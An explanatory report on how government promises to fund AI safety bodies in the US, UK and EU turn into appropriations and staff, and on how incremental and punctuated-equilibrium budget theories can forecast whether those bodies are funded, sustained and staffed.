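# Predicting whether government AI safety commitments get funded and staffed

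## How a government promise becomes money and staff

Since 2023, several governments have founded public bodies to deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Their work includes testing AI models, writing technical standards and enforcing laws. Among the best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute), the European Union's AI Office, and the American body that began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice (the US center). A president or minister usually announces such a body in a speech or an order, often with a sum of money attached. Some bodies have then won lasting budgets and filled their posts, while others have stayed small or relied on staff on loan.

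Follow-through here means that an announced body gets money, keeps it and hires its staff. A government funds an office in many stages, and at most of them the money can be reduced or stopped. Each stage also produces a figure that someone can quote as the budget. The American process has the most stages, so it comes first.

### The United States

Announcing a commitment does not fund it. The Constitution allows federal spending only under an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose, usually for one year. A president can still order a department to open an office, and the department can often start with money it already has. Shifting funds within one budget account ("reprogramming") is generally legal unless a statute restricts it, according to *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), an overview by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research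 staff. Shifting funds between accounts requires specific permission from Congress. Congress sometimes restricts reprogramming too. For example, its 2023 spending act barred the Department of Homeland Security from creating a program this way unless the department gave the appropriations committees 15 days' notice. An office may therefore open quickly with money that Congress meant for something else, and a later order can close it just as quickly.

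An authorization, a law that creates a body or permits spending up to a limit, is a firmer start. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorization provides no money. It is easy to mistake for funding because it often contains a dollar figure. Congress may later give the body less than the authorized sum, or nothing, even where the authorizing law says "not less than" a certain amount. The body's legal duties then remain, and its agency may not pay for them with funds that Congress provided for other purposes. Either chamber can stop an authorization by declining to pass it, and the president can veto it.

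House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require Congress to authorize a program before appropriating money for it. An appropriation for something Congress never authorized is still valid law. An agency's general founding law can be enough authorization, so a new office inside an existing agency may not need its own law. An executive order alone does not count as authorization under House rules. If a bill includes money based only on an executive order, a member can object, and the objection removes the money unless the House has waived the rule.

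Meanwhile, the executive branch writes its request. Agencies send their proposals to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year begins on October 1. OMB examiners review the proposals and return decisions in a step called passback. An agency can appeal, but OMB or the president can end a proposal at this stage without a public vote. The president's budget request is due to Congress in early February. This calendar is slow for a field like AI. If a president announces a new office in March, it is too late for that year's request, and the next request covers a fiscal year that starts about 19 months after the announcement. The president can shorten the wait by amending the request or asking for a supplemental appropriation.

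The administration's budget request is only a recommendation, and sometimes a poor guide to the result. The commerce, justice and science bill funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US center. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested 17.9% less for the whole bill than the year before, while the Senate committee proposed 0.5% more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Congress provided 0.2% more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The request was almost $15 billion below the final amount.

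Congress divides annual spending into 12 bills, each with its own subcommittee in each chamber. According to *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022), the subcommittee's chair usually writes the first draft, the subcommittee and then the full committee amend it, and the whole chamber takes it up. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which floor amendments members may offer. A subcommittee chair can therefore drop a small office from the bill by leaving it out of the first draft. The two chambers must then agree on one text, and the president must sign it.

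Even the signed act may not mention the office. Appropriations acts mostly give lump sums to large accounts. NIST's main research account received $1.249 billion for fiscal 2026, and a team of a few dozen people is too small to show up in a figure that size. The sum for a small body more often appears in report language, which is the committee's written instructions accompanying the bill, or in the joint statement that negotiators issue with the final version. Report language is not binding like a statute, but Aherne (2023) notes in *Appropriations Report Language* that Congress generally expects agencies to comply. A small office can still be vulnerable. In Aherne's example, a House committee report set aside $20 million for the Energy Department's Office of Economic Impact and Diversity, inside a larger administrative account. A member then proposed a floor amendment to bar the office from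 receiving any money under the act. If the amendment had become law, the office could not have received the $20 million.

Totals for the parent agency can also be misleading. NIST's research account fell by $223 million, about a fifth, in fiscal 2025 because Congress dropped the previous year's earmarks, which are funds lawmakers assign to named outside projects. The drop is therefore a poor guide to funding for NIST's own laboratories.

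Congress rarely finishes all this by October 1. When it doesn't, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at last year's rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) counts at least one in 46 of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025. Between fiscal 1998 and 2025, agencies spent an average of 118 days a year on stopgap money. At last year's rate, an office gets last year's sum multiplied by the fraction of the year the resolution covers. An office that had $10 million last year would get about $2 million for 72 days.

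Under a continuing resolution, an office that had no funding last year gets none, and the resolution typically also forbids agencies to begin activities that Congress did not fund the year before. Congress can write in an exception (an "anomaly"), and an agency can sometimes use money left over from earlier years. Otherwise, a new office has to wait. If the resolution runs to the end of the fiscal year, the office has to wait at least until the next one, as could have happened in 2025. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 full-year resolutions signed since fiscal 1977, each covering at least one regular appropriations bill.

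A continuing resolution also protects an office that already has a budget, by holding its funding at last year's level. The current resolution, which runs from October 1 to December 11, 2026, keeps NASA at $24.4 billion, although the administration had asked for $18.8 billion (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). None of the 12 regular appropriations bills had cleared Congress when the House approved the resolution on September 1. The president signed it the next night (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its own bills on November 16, almost seven weeks into the fiscal year they are meant to fund.

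Once a full appropriation passes, OMB still has to release the money, in a step called apportionment. The law requires this step so that agencies do not run out of funds early. OMB can attach legally binding footnotes to an apportionment, and the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* (2025) describes what they can do. In 2019 OMB used them to hold back security assistance for Ukraine. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, later judged the hold unlawful.

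The footnotes have since become more demanding. Earlier administrations generally asked agencies for a spend plan, a document setting out how they would use their money. Some footnotes now block all spending until OMB approves the plan, according to the advocacy group Protect Democracy's *Flagging anomalous apportionments* (2026). Others restrict an agency to payroll and basic running costs, so a testing office could pay its staff but not sign a new contract for computing. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown University, told The Spokesman-Review that such conditions turn OMB from a one-time seller of land into a "very intrusive landlord". OMB can also block money that lasts several years from being spent this year by reserving it for a later one, a practice that Lawfare found has grown since early 2025. Outsiders can check some of this in OpenOMB, a public database that lists 6,561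 approved apportionments for fiscal 2026.

A president can also propose to cancel money outright, and may legally withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that President Trump proposed canceling more than $800 million across 11 accounts on September 25, 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year. The money therefore expires before the 45 days are up. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) rejects this tactic because a president may delay money but may not hold it until it expires. The courts have not settled the question. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to block a similar cancellation of $4.9 billion in foreign aid, though it gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs.

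Hiring comes last. The agency has to define each post, advertise it, choose someone and often wait for a security clearance. Some agencies have a special hiring authority, which is legal permission to recruit outside the normal procedures or pay limits. A hiring freeze can stop everything at this stage, even if the agency keeps its full appropriation.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's process is shorter because the government controls nearly all of it. Every few years the Treasury, the finance ministry, holds a spending review, which sets each department's spending limits for several years. A new institute inside a department normally has no limit of its own, so the department's ministers and officials decide its share and can change it between reviews.

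Each spring, departments present their Main Estimates to Parliament. The House of Commons votes on them, and an act, usually passed in July, makes the spending lawful. An earlier vote covers the first months of the financial year, which starts in April, and Supplementary Estimates adjust the totals near the end of the year. Members can reduce an Estimate but not increase it, and in practice a majority government gets its Estimates through unchanged. The Treasury therefore has the real power to stop a British body during a spending review, and the parent department has it afterwards. The department also hires the staff, within its own limits on pay and headcount.

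### The European Union

The EU sets its spending ceilings for seven years at a time. The member governments must approve this framework unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent to it. The current framework ends in 2027. Each year, the European Commission drafts a budget within the ceilings, and the Council (the member governments) and the Parliament amend the draft and must agree on the final version. If they fail to agree, the EU runs on "provisional twelfths", roughly a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, which is similar to an American continuing resolution.

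The EU's annual budget limits posts separately from spending. Its establishment plan is a table that caps each institution's permanent and temporary posts by grade. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its number of these posts depends on the Commission's caps and on how the Commission allocates posts internally. The Commission can also take on contract staff and officials on loan from national governments, whom the plan does not cover. An EU office can therefore have money but too few posts, or have posts it has not yet filled.

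### Three tests

With so many stages, "did the government keep its promise?" has no clear answer until someone says what would count. Three tests make up follow-through here:

- **Funded:** the first full budget after the announcement contains an identified sum for the body.
- **Sustained:** that sum keeps its value after inflation for three budgets, counting the first.
- **Staffed:** people fill at least four fifths of the planned posts.

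These thresholds are working choices, not set by any law or budget office, and somebody else could reasonably pick two budgets or nine tenths of the posts. The first test skips the year of the announcement because a department can cover that year with redirected money. In the United States, three budgets cover a long enough period to include a congressional election. Requiring only four fifths of the posts to be filled allows for ordinary turnover.

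The tests are harder to pass in some countries than in others. An American body needs three separate appropriations to pass the second test, whereas a single British spending review can cover all three years. The result of the third test depends on which staffing plan is used, because a government can "fill" an office by cutting the number of planned posts.

### An invented office

Suppose a president announces an AI testing office at $100 million over five years. Congress authorizes $20 million a year. For the first full fiscal year it appropriates $8 million, which the joint statement names. By the end of that year the office has spent $5 million, and 20 people are at work out of a planned 50. All four sums could appear in the press as "the budget":

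| Figure | What it measures | A headline it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The president's five-year promise | "White House puts $100 million into AI testing" |
| $20 million | The most that the authorization permits in a year | "Congress backs AI office at $20 million a year" |
| $8 million | What the office may spend this year | "AI office gets $8 million" |
| $5 million | What the office did spend | "AI office runs on $5 million" |

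The authorization matches the promise, since $100 million over five years is $20 million a year. The appropriation is 40% of that yearly rate and the spending is 25%, so a reader who checked only the authorization would miss the shortfall.

The office passes the funded test because a full budget lists a sum for it by name. The sum is far below what was promised, but this doesn't affect the result, which is a reason to report the shortfall alongside it. The office fails the staffed test because only 40% of its posts are filled. It is too early to judge whether the office is sustained. To pass that test with inflation at 3%, it would need about $8.2 million in the second budget and $8.5 million in the third.

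The office could not have passed the test with this appropriation, however well it recruited. It spent $250,000 per person, counting all costs, so $8 million pays for 32 people, and the test requires 40. Of the 30 empty posts, 18 are empty because Congress did not provide the money, and the other 12 because the office did not hire people it could afford. If the appropriation was for one year only, the unspent $3 million expires on September 30, and the office cannot use it to fill those 12 posts later.

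## The incremental view: next year's budget follows last year's

The invented testing office received $8 million for its first full year, so the simplest forecast for its second year is $8 million again, or slightly more. This forecast rests on incrementalism, the theory that a body's budget changes in small steps from its base, which is the sum it received last year. American political scientists developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s.

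### Why officials prefer small changes

Incrementalism began as a theory about decisions in general. In *The Science of 'Muddling' Through*, Lindblom (1959) described two ways an official could set policy on inflation. In the first, which he called the root method, the official lists every value at stake, such as full employment, business profits and the safety of small savings, and works out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official then compares every possible policy, including abolishing all prices and markets, and chooses the best. In the second, which he called the branch method or "muddling through", the official picks one fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and compares a handful of policies close to the present one.

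Lindblom thought that officials mostly use the branch method, and that they are right to, because nobody has the time or knowledge to compare every option. It also makes agreement easier, because people can support the same policy for different reasons. One legislator may want an AI testing office for national security and another for consumer protection, but both can vote to raise its budget by 5% without agreeing on its purpose. If a small step is a mistake, officials can usually correct it the next year.

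### The base and the fair share

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, applied this thinking to the federal budget in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), drawing on interviews with the people who made the budget. He found that they rarely reviewed everything an agency spent. They assumed that most of last year's activities would continue, and argued about the increase. Each agency also expected a "fair share", meaning that its budget would rise or fall roughly in line with those of other agencies.

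One reason was lack of time. Dempster and Wildavsky (1980), in *Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process*, point out that a very small number of people had to reconcile all the requests. Department budget officers had a few weeks in September and October, and OMB's analysts had a few weeks in October and November. An account from 1954 describes budget offices that could estimate the final requests "almost overnight" to within 3 or 4%. Such quick estimates are much easier if this year's requests look like last year's, and the offices could hardly have made them by studying the merits of each program.

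Agencies also have to coexist. If budgets followed merit or political fashion, an agency could gain a lot one year and lose it the next. Accepting a fair share limits both its gains in good years and its losses in bad ones.

John Crecine and Gregory Fischer turned this idea of fairness into a formula, the proportional cut, in a 1971 study of the Defense Department that built on work by Martin Shubik. Dempster and Wildavsky then applied it to the rest of the government. Suppose three agencies ask for $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, and the president's total target is $90 million. OMB cuts each request by 10%, to $54 million, $27 million and $9 million, without needing to know anything about the programs. The formula also gives agencies a reason to ask for too much. If the smallest agency had asked for $12 million, it would have received about $10.6 million.

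Some agencies escaped the proportional cut. From fiscal 1956 to 1968, these included NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which Dempster and Wildavsky connected with the space race and the Cold War. From 1969 to 1973, the list also included the Commerce Department, the parent of today's NIST. A small office's prospects may therefore depend on both its own base and how well its parent is protected.

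Continuing resolutions reinforce the same habits, since nobody has to defend last year's rate to get it again.

### The equations

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky put the theory into mathematical form in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). The simplest version has two equations:

- **Request:** xₜ = βyₜ₋₁ + ξₜ
- **Appropriation:** yₜ = αxₜ + ηₜ

Here xₜ is the president's request for an agency in year t, and yₜ is what Congress appropriates. The agency asks for β times last year's appropriation, where β is usually more than 1. Congress grants α times the request, where α is usually less than 1. The error terms, ξₜ and ηₜ, cover one-off events that affect the request or the appropriation.

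For example, an agency that received $10 million last year might ask for $11 million, so β is 1.10. Congress grants $10.5 million, so α is about 0.95. The agency has gained $500,000, and Congress has cut its request by $500,000, so both can claim some success. Putting the request equation into the appropriation equation gives:

yₜ = αβyₜ₋₁ + (αξₜ + ηₜ)

The product αβ is the agency's normal growth factor, which in the example is 1.05, or 5% growth a year. The errors have lasting effects because each year's appropriation becomes the next year's base. If Congress adds an unexpected $1 million once, and the agency then grows at 5% as before, its budget ten years later will be about $1.6 million higher than it would have been.

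The 1966 paper fitted equations of this kind to 56 non-defense agencies over fiscal 1947 to 1963, and the same researchers later extended the work to 116. For nearly every agency in the first sample, the correlation between the congressional equation's results and the actual appropriations was above 0.9. The simple pair of equations was the most common best fit. However, some agencies seemed to base their requests on their own previous request instead of on what Congress had granted. In other cases the equations needed an extra term for the gap between last year's request and last year's appropriation, as though each side were adjusting to the other's tactics.

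The coefficients sometimes changed. The researchers used a statistical test to look for "shift points", years in which an agency's old values of α or β stopped fitting and new ones began. Many fell in the first two years of the Eisenhower administration, when both the presidency and Congress had changed hands. The researchers also checked documents for some of the shifts and traced most of these to particular political, economic or social events. Dempster and Wildavsky concluded that the process responds to the outside world, but only after enough pressure has built up to cause an abrupt change.

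Predicting new data is a harder test than fitting old data. The researchers added political and economic variables for 53 of the agencies and used the results to predict fiscal 1964 to 1968. The congressional equation did well and the request equation poorly. Later adding the proportional cut for OMB's major agencies and departments improved both the fit and the predictions. The researchers also found few signs that appropriations rose before elections.

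In the US commerce, justice and science bill for fiscal 2026, the model's prediction that spending stays close to last year's held up better than its account of who cuts and who adds. The president cut and Congress restored, reversing their usual roles, with β at about 0.82 and α at about 1.22. But the product of the two was almost exactly 1, so last year's figure would have predicted the total far better than the president's request.

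### What a close fit can hide

That example concerns a whole bill, however, and a bill's total can stay stable while the amounts inside it change a lot. Natchez and Bupp made this objection to the 1966 equations in *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process* (1973). They followed 23 programs over fifteen years at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear programs. Bupp had worked on the commission's staff and had access to its internal financial records.

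Natchez and Bupp found intense competition for money inside the agency. Some programs grew while others shrank, and much of this change canceled out in the total. Someone had to fight for a program even to keep its existing funding. "There is nothing simple or automatic about continuing," they wrote. Their evidence comes from a single agency, though, one that Dempster and Wildavsky later found to be outside the proportional cut. It also covers only how the executive branch drew up the budget, not what Congress did with it.

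Their objection matters for AI bodies because many of them are programs rather than agencies. NIST's total budget could stay level while its managers moved money between the US center and another laboratory.

A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. An agency whose budget doubles every year would fit the equations perfectly, with αβ equal to 2, even though the changes are large. Bailey and O'Connor made this kind of objection in *Operationalizing Incrementalism* (1975), arguing that researchers had to separate an incremental process from incremental results. Bargaining from the base can produce large changes, and other processes can produce small ones. Wanat, in *Bases of Budgetary Incrementalism* (1974), used sensitivity tests to show that the correlations could not establish that agencies and Congress were acting strategically. Even random data can produce results that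 look incremental. Budgets that grow steadily for 17 years will tend to show a high correlation between one year and the next under many different rules, because the early figures are all low and the late ones all high.

It is therefore better to look at the size of the changes directly. Anderson and Harbridge, in *Incrementalism in Appropriations*, did this for American domestic discretionary spending from 1955 to 2002, adjusting for inflation. Their data go down to 1,539 "subaccounts", the individual lines within an agency's accounts. The percentages below count increases and cuts together:

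| Level | Median yearly change | Changes of 10% or less | Changes of more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaccount | 11.2% | 47.2% | 23.6% |
| Agency | 9.2% | 53.5% | 12.8% |
| Whole appropriations bill | 14.7% | 41.0% | 26.4% |

Budgets look most incremental at the agency level, which is what the 1966 paper studied. Subaccounts, which are closer in size to an AI safety body, were almost twice as likely as agencies to change by more than half. If a small budget line has a 47% chance of staying within 10% of the previous year's level in any one year, and the years are independent, it has only about a 22% chance of doing so two years running. This shows how often a forecast of "about the same as last year" would be wrong. It is not the chance of passing the sustained test, because many of the larger changes are increases.

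The table may overstate the instability somewhat. Anderson and Harbridge assigned money to the calendar year in which Congress passed it, to match budgets to particular Congresses. If a bill slips from December to January, one year can look empty and the next twice as large. This would help explain why whole bills seem so volatile.

They also found that when the House, Senate or presidency changed hands, the spread between large increases and large cuts was about 31% wider at the subaccount level. The estimate for agencies was similar but not statistically significant. A new majority or president can thus change a small budget line considerably, and a forecast based on the parent agency's history might miss this.

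*On Change* (Dempster and Wildavsky, 1979) replied to the critics by defining incrementalism as regularity. By this definition, a budget that grows by 30% every year is incremental, and one that grows by 2%, then 9%, then 1% may not be. This answers the complaint about size and fits the equations, which never required αβ to be close to 1. But it makes the theory less useful for forecasting a young body's budget, because a forecaster needs to know the regular growth rate, and it takes several budgets to find out whether there is one.

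In Wildavsky's original account, a few members of the appropriations subcommittees could dominate decisions. *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting* (Jones and McCaffery, 1994) reports that he later thought the earlier consensus had broken down, leaving budgets "bitterly contested and generally late". By his count, Congress had passed the defense appropriation on time in only 3 of 15 years.

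In Anderson and Harbridge's data, the share of subaccount changes within 10% rose from 39.2% in 1955–1979 to 51.9% in 1980–2002, although one might expect more conflict to produce larger changes. Continuing resolutions may be part of the explanation. Lindblom thought small changes were easier to agree on, but if Congress can't agree on any change, funding continues at last year's rate.

### Large changes from an ordinary routine

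Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky treated large changes mainly as interruptions, in which outside events force new equations to replace the old ones. Padgett's *Bounded Rationality in Budgetary Research* (1980) proposed a different process, serial judgment, in which the same routine produces both small and large changes.

In this model, an official starts from the historical base and considers a limited number of alternatives in order, each further from the base than the last. The official stops at the first one that seems acceptable. This usually happens early, so the change is small. Occasionally the official rejects several options in a row and ends up far from the base.

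The same way of choosing a budget can produce large increases rarely or fairly often, depending on how likely each option is to be good enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official is deciding how much to increase a program's budget. The official considers no change, then 5%, then 10%, continuing in 5-point steps, and stops at the first option that is good enough. If each option has a one in two chance of being good enough, seven decisions in eight will end at 10% or less, and only one in 64 will reach 30% or more. If the program is controversial and each option has only a one in five chance, about half the decisions will still end at 10% or less, but about one in four will reach 30% or more. The same reasoning applies to cuts, with the official working downward.

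Padgett tested serial judgment against the 1966 theory using internal OMB planning documents from the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson years, and serial judgment fit the documents better. Serial judgment predicts that most programs will stay near the base most of the time, but also that radical and even "catastrophic" changes are a normal result of routine budgeting. The documents cover domestic budgeting inside the executive branch, so they do not test whether Congress works the same way.

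Padgett's result gives forecasters a reason to allow for a large budget change even in a year without a crisis or a change of government. A disputed AI office could lose a third of its budget in such a year if the officials reviewing it find none of the smaller cuts acceptable. The result also foreshadowed later findings that many budget changes are tiny and a few are huge, which is the starting point for the punctuated view.

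Researchers disagree about how much of incrementalism survives. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) wrote that the model did not survive its critics, but that nobody had replaced it with a viable alternative. Thompson, Hand and Dothan, however, credit the wider family of theories that includes Padgett's with "remarkable success" in explaining spending by programs and departments. These judgments are compatible, because last year's budget remains a good starting point for a forecast, but the old equations understate how far a small program can move from it.

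### What the theory predicts for a new body

The 1966 equations cannot predict whether a newly announced body will pass the funded test. A new body had no appropriation last year, so yₜ₋₁ is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. Money can appear only through an error term, which makes the founding of an agency a random event in this theory.

Without an agreed fair share, it is much harder to work out what an agency should get, and Wildavsky noted that this happens "when an agency or problem is new". An AI safety office is usually new, and so is the problem it works on. It has no previous budget to start from and often no similar office to compare it with, so its first budget is unusually open to bargaining.

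There is also less evidence on new budget lines than on old ones. Anderson and Harbridge left the year of creation out of their main figures because a percentage change from zero is undefined. When they included it, by assuming that each new line had received $1,000 the year before, they found even less support for incrementalism. Their data has an entry for each subaccount in each year, and almost three quarters of these entries had no appropriation because lines are created and ended so often.

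Once a body has its first appropriation, the theory makes a strong prediction. Leaving out the error terms, its budget after n years is:

yₙ = y₀(αβ)ⁿ

Every later appropriation is proportional to the first, y₀. If one office starts with $10 million and another with $20 million, and both grow at the same rate, the second is still twice as large after 30 years. The body passes the sustained test as long as αβ at least keeps up with inflation, so a small office that keeps receiving its usual increase can last for decades without becoming large.

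Suppose an office starts at $10 million and its supporters think the job needs $100 million. The number of years it takes to grow tenfold is ln(10) divided by ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate. Inflation makes the wait longer, because $100 million will buy less by the time the office gets it:

| Growth per year | Years to reach $100 million | Years to reach ten times the original value, with 3% inflation |
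|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 120 |
| 10% | 24 | 35 |

The invented testing office has a smaller gap to close, since it can afford 32 people and needs 40 to pass the staffed test. If its budget grows by 5% a year and its cost per person by 3%, it will be able to afford 40 people in about 12 years. Affording all 50 planned posts will take about 23 years, and by then the original staffing plan would probably be obsolete.

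A large first appropriation would shorten the wait, but only if budget makers treat it as part of the base, the spending they expect to continue. They may not expect to repeat an equipment purchase or a one-time grant. For example, a $20 million appropriation that includes $12 million for computers may leave a base of only $8 million. Forecasting the second budget would therefore require knowing how much of the first paid for recurring costs such as salaries.

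The alternative is to grow much faster than usual. Going from $10 million to $100 million in five years requires growing about 58% a year. Dempster and Wildavsky name NASA and the National Institutes of Health as outstanding exceptions to the rule that Congress cuts requests, but the incremental equations give no way to predict which new body will be the next exception.

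## The punctuated view: long stability, then large jumps

According to punctuated equilibrium theory, governments leave most programs almost unchanged for long periods and occasionally change one by a very large amount, which is called a punctuation. The theory accounts for both the stable years and the jumps that incrementalism cannot explain, such as when a small body grows several times over in a few years or loses most of its money in a single year.

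The name comes from biology. In 1972 the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied the idea to American government in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and later extended it to budgets.

### How a government ignores a problem and then overreacts

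According to the theory, Congress and the president can seriously consider only a few issues at a time, so they leave most to small groups of specialists: agency officials, interest groups and members of the relevant committees. Hundreds of these specialist groups can work at once. As long as an issue stays with its specialists, its budget usually changes in the small steps that Wildavsky described.

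The specialists often share a simple picture of their issue, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy image. In the 1950s, most people who made policy on nuclear power saw it as technical progress, and they gave little weight to evidence about accidents or waste that did not fit this image. Once opponents persuaded a wider public to think about danger instead, politicians who had never dealt with nuclear power began to intervene, and the specialists lost control.

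Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, call this pattern disproportionate information processing. They argue that governments rarely lack information, because agencies, lobbyists, academics and journalists supply far more than anyone can use. Officials have to ignore most of it, including some that later turns out to be important. Meanwhile, a problem they overlook may get worse, widening the gap between the problem and the policy.

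Friction, meaning the rules, vetoes and limits of attention that slow a government's response to new information, makes the delay longer. Jones and Baumgartner distinguish it from gridlock, in which nothing can move. With friction, pressure can build until it overcomes the resistance, and the change is then larger because it came late.

Suppose an AI testing office needs $10 million this year and $1 million more each year after that. A government without friction would raise its budget to $11 million, then $12 million, and so on. With friction, the budget might stay at $10 million for five years, until an accident puts AI testing in the news. By then the office needs $15 million, so its budget is a third too small. Congress, in a hurry, raises it to $18 million, which is a fifth too large.

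An event like this can set off positive feedback. News coverage leads to hearings, which lead to more coverage, and each round brings in politicians who want something done. But no fixed level of danger triggers the process. Jones and Baumgartner point out that a problem may get a response in a quiet year but not when other issues crowd it out. The party in power and the strength of outside campaigns also matter.

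Elections are another possible cause of sudden change, since they bring in people with different preferences. If they were the main cause, Congress should pass more major laws in the year after an election than in the following year. Jones and Baumgartner examined 576 of the most important laws passed between 1948 and 1998 and found that Congress passed 280 in the first year of its two-year term and 296 in the second. This is fairly weak evidence, because a new majority may need more than a year to write a law, but it suggests that large changes can happen without a recent election.

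### What budget records show

If officials adjusted each budget promptly to many independent pieces of information, the yearly changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction should produce a leptokurtic distribution, which has more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than the bell curve.

In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) tested whether changes in 60 categories of US spending from fiscal 1947 to 2003 fit a normal curve. They used budget authority, the legal power to commit the government to spending, adjusted for inflation. The distribution of changes had a tall central peak and long tails, and it did not fit a normal curve even when they calculated the curve without the top 5% of outliers.

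Jones and Baumgartner describe much the same data in more detail. The most common change was an increase of a little over 4%, and a large share of the changes fell between a 4% cut and a 12% increase. But in 75 cases a category grew by more than 130% in one year. With about 60 categories and more than 50 years of data, that is around one in 40 yearly changes. Increases outnumbered cuts, although cuts of 25% were not unusual.

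Many of these jumps went against the general direction of spending. In fiscal 1956, when President Eisenhower and Congress were expanding domestic programs, funds for higher education, elementary education and education research each fell by more than 25%. In fiscal 1982, the first year of President Reagan's large domestic cuts, spending to stabilize farm incomes rose by 77%. A forecast based only on the direction of the whole budget would have missed these changes.

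The pattern also appears outside the United States. In Denmark, for example, the median program grew by only 1.4% between 1985 and 1986, but Breunig (2006) found that funding for energy and the environment fell by more than 20% while funding for the foreign affairs and justice ministries rose by 13%.

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), pools research on presidential and parliamentary democracies in Europe and North America, making it the broadest comparison. They found that budget changes followed a power function, in which the frequency of changes falls much more slowly with size than under a bell curve. For instance, if the chance of exceeding a given change falls with the square of its size, a change of more than 100% is a quarter as likely as one of more than 50%. National budgets were more punctuated than local ones, and differences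 between countries corresponded to differences in their formal institutions.

Researchers often identify a power function by plotting the data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Christian Breunig, who co-wrote the study, and Jones himself later argued that such plots can mislead and that the claim needs formal statistical tests (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020, *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*). So the word "law" may be too strong. Forecasters don't need an exact formula, though, as long as they know that very large changes are much more common than a bell curve would imply.

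Long tails do not prove that attention causes the jumps, since Padgett's model of officials working through a list of options also produces them without any news coverage or public alarm. Comparing stages of the policy process gives better evidence for friction. If friction matters, changes should become more punctuated as an issue passes through more rules and vetoes. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen (2003) found this pattern in the United States, where newspaper coverage, congressional hearings and bill introductions were all less punctuated than laws and budgets. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) found that friction also increased at later stages in Belgium and Denmark.

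### Measuring the jumps: kurtosis and L-kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. To calculate it, a researcher divides each value's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, raises the result to the fourth power and takes the average. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Because of the fourth power, a value three standard deviations from the mean counts 81 times as much as a value one standard deviation away, so one extreme year or one typing error can dominate the result.

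Budget researchers often instead use L-kurtosis, which depends on gaps between values and is less sensitive to a single outlier. It is a ratio based on yearly changes. For any four changes, the gap between the middle two is multiplied by three and subtracted from the gap between the highest and lowest. The numerator is one quarter of the average result across every possible set of four. The denominator is half the average gap between any two changes. A normal distribution scores about 0.123, and the maximum is 1.

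With exactly seven yearly changes there is a shortcut. Sort the changes from lowest to highest. The outer gap O is the highest minus the lowest, the middle gap M is the second highest minus the second lowest, and the inner gap I is the third highest minus the third lowest. Then:

L-kurtosis = 3(O − M − I) / (3O + 2M + I)

Here are two invented offices, with their yearly budget changes in percent:

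| Office | Changes, in order of year | O | M | I | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts every year | +3, +9, −3, +14, 0, −8, +6 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 0.125 |
| Usually still, one jump | +2, +3, −2, +4, +50, +1, +6 | 52 | 5 | 2 | 0.804 |

The first office's budget changes a lot, but the changes are spread evenly, so its score is almost exactly that of a normal distribution. The second office has smaller changes in most years and a far higher score. If its 50% increase had been 8%, the score would have been only 0.214. A single year can change the score this much in a short series, so researchers usually pool hundreds of changes from many programs.

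The calculation also doesn't depend on the order of the years, so the second office would score 0.804 whether its jump came in the first year or the last.

### Does attention come before money?

Federal spending on crime is one of the theory's main examples. In the late 1960s, newspaper coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled after inflation between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that attention and spending were linked, but they could not tell which of the three kinds of attention rose first, and they did not measure the delay between attention and spending. The dates suggest that most of the money arrived within about four years of the peak in attention.

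Crime levels are a poor guide to when federal spending on crime rose. According to Jones and Baumgartner, crime kept rising in the 1970s while federal spending on it stayed flat. Spending then grew strongly from 1983 through the 1990s, while crime was falling. The welfare debate also began without a surge in the number of recipients. Public concern peaked in 1993, when 12% of Americans named welfare as the most important problem, and Congress replaced the main program for poor families in 1996. For AI, this implies that evidence of growing risk may not be enough to produce a budget increase, and that an increase may come when the evidence has hardly changed.

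Spending growth credited to a famous event sometimes began before it. American spending on science and space rose sharply after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, but science and technology had already received a major increase in fiscal 1956. Sputnik can explain the size of the later increases better than the start of the growth.

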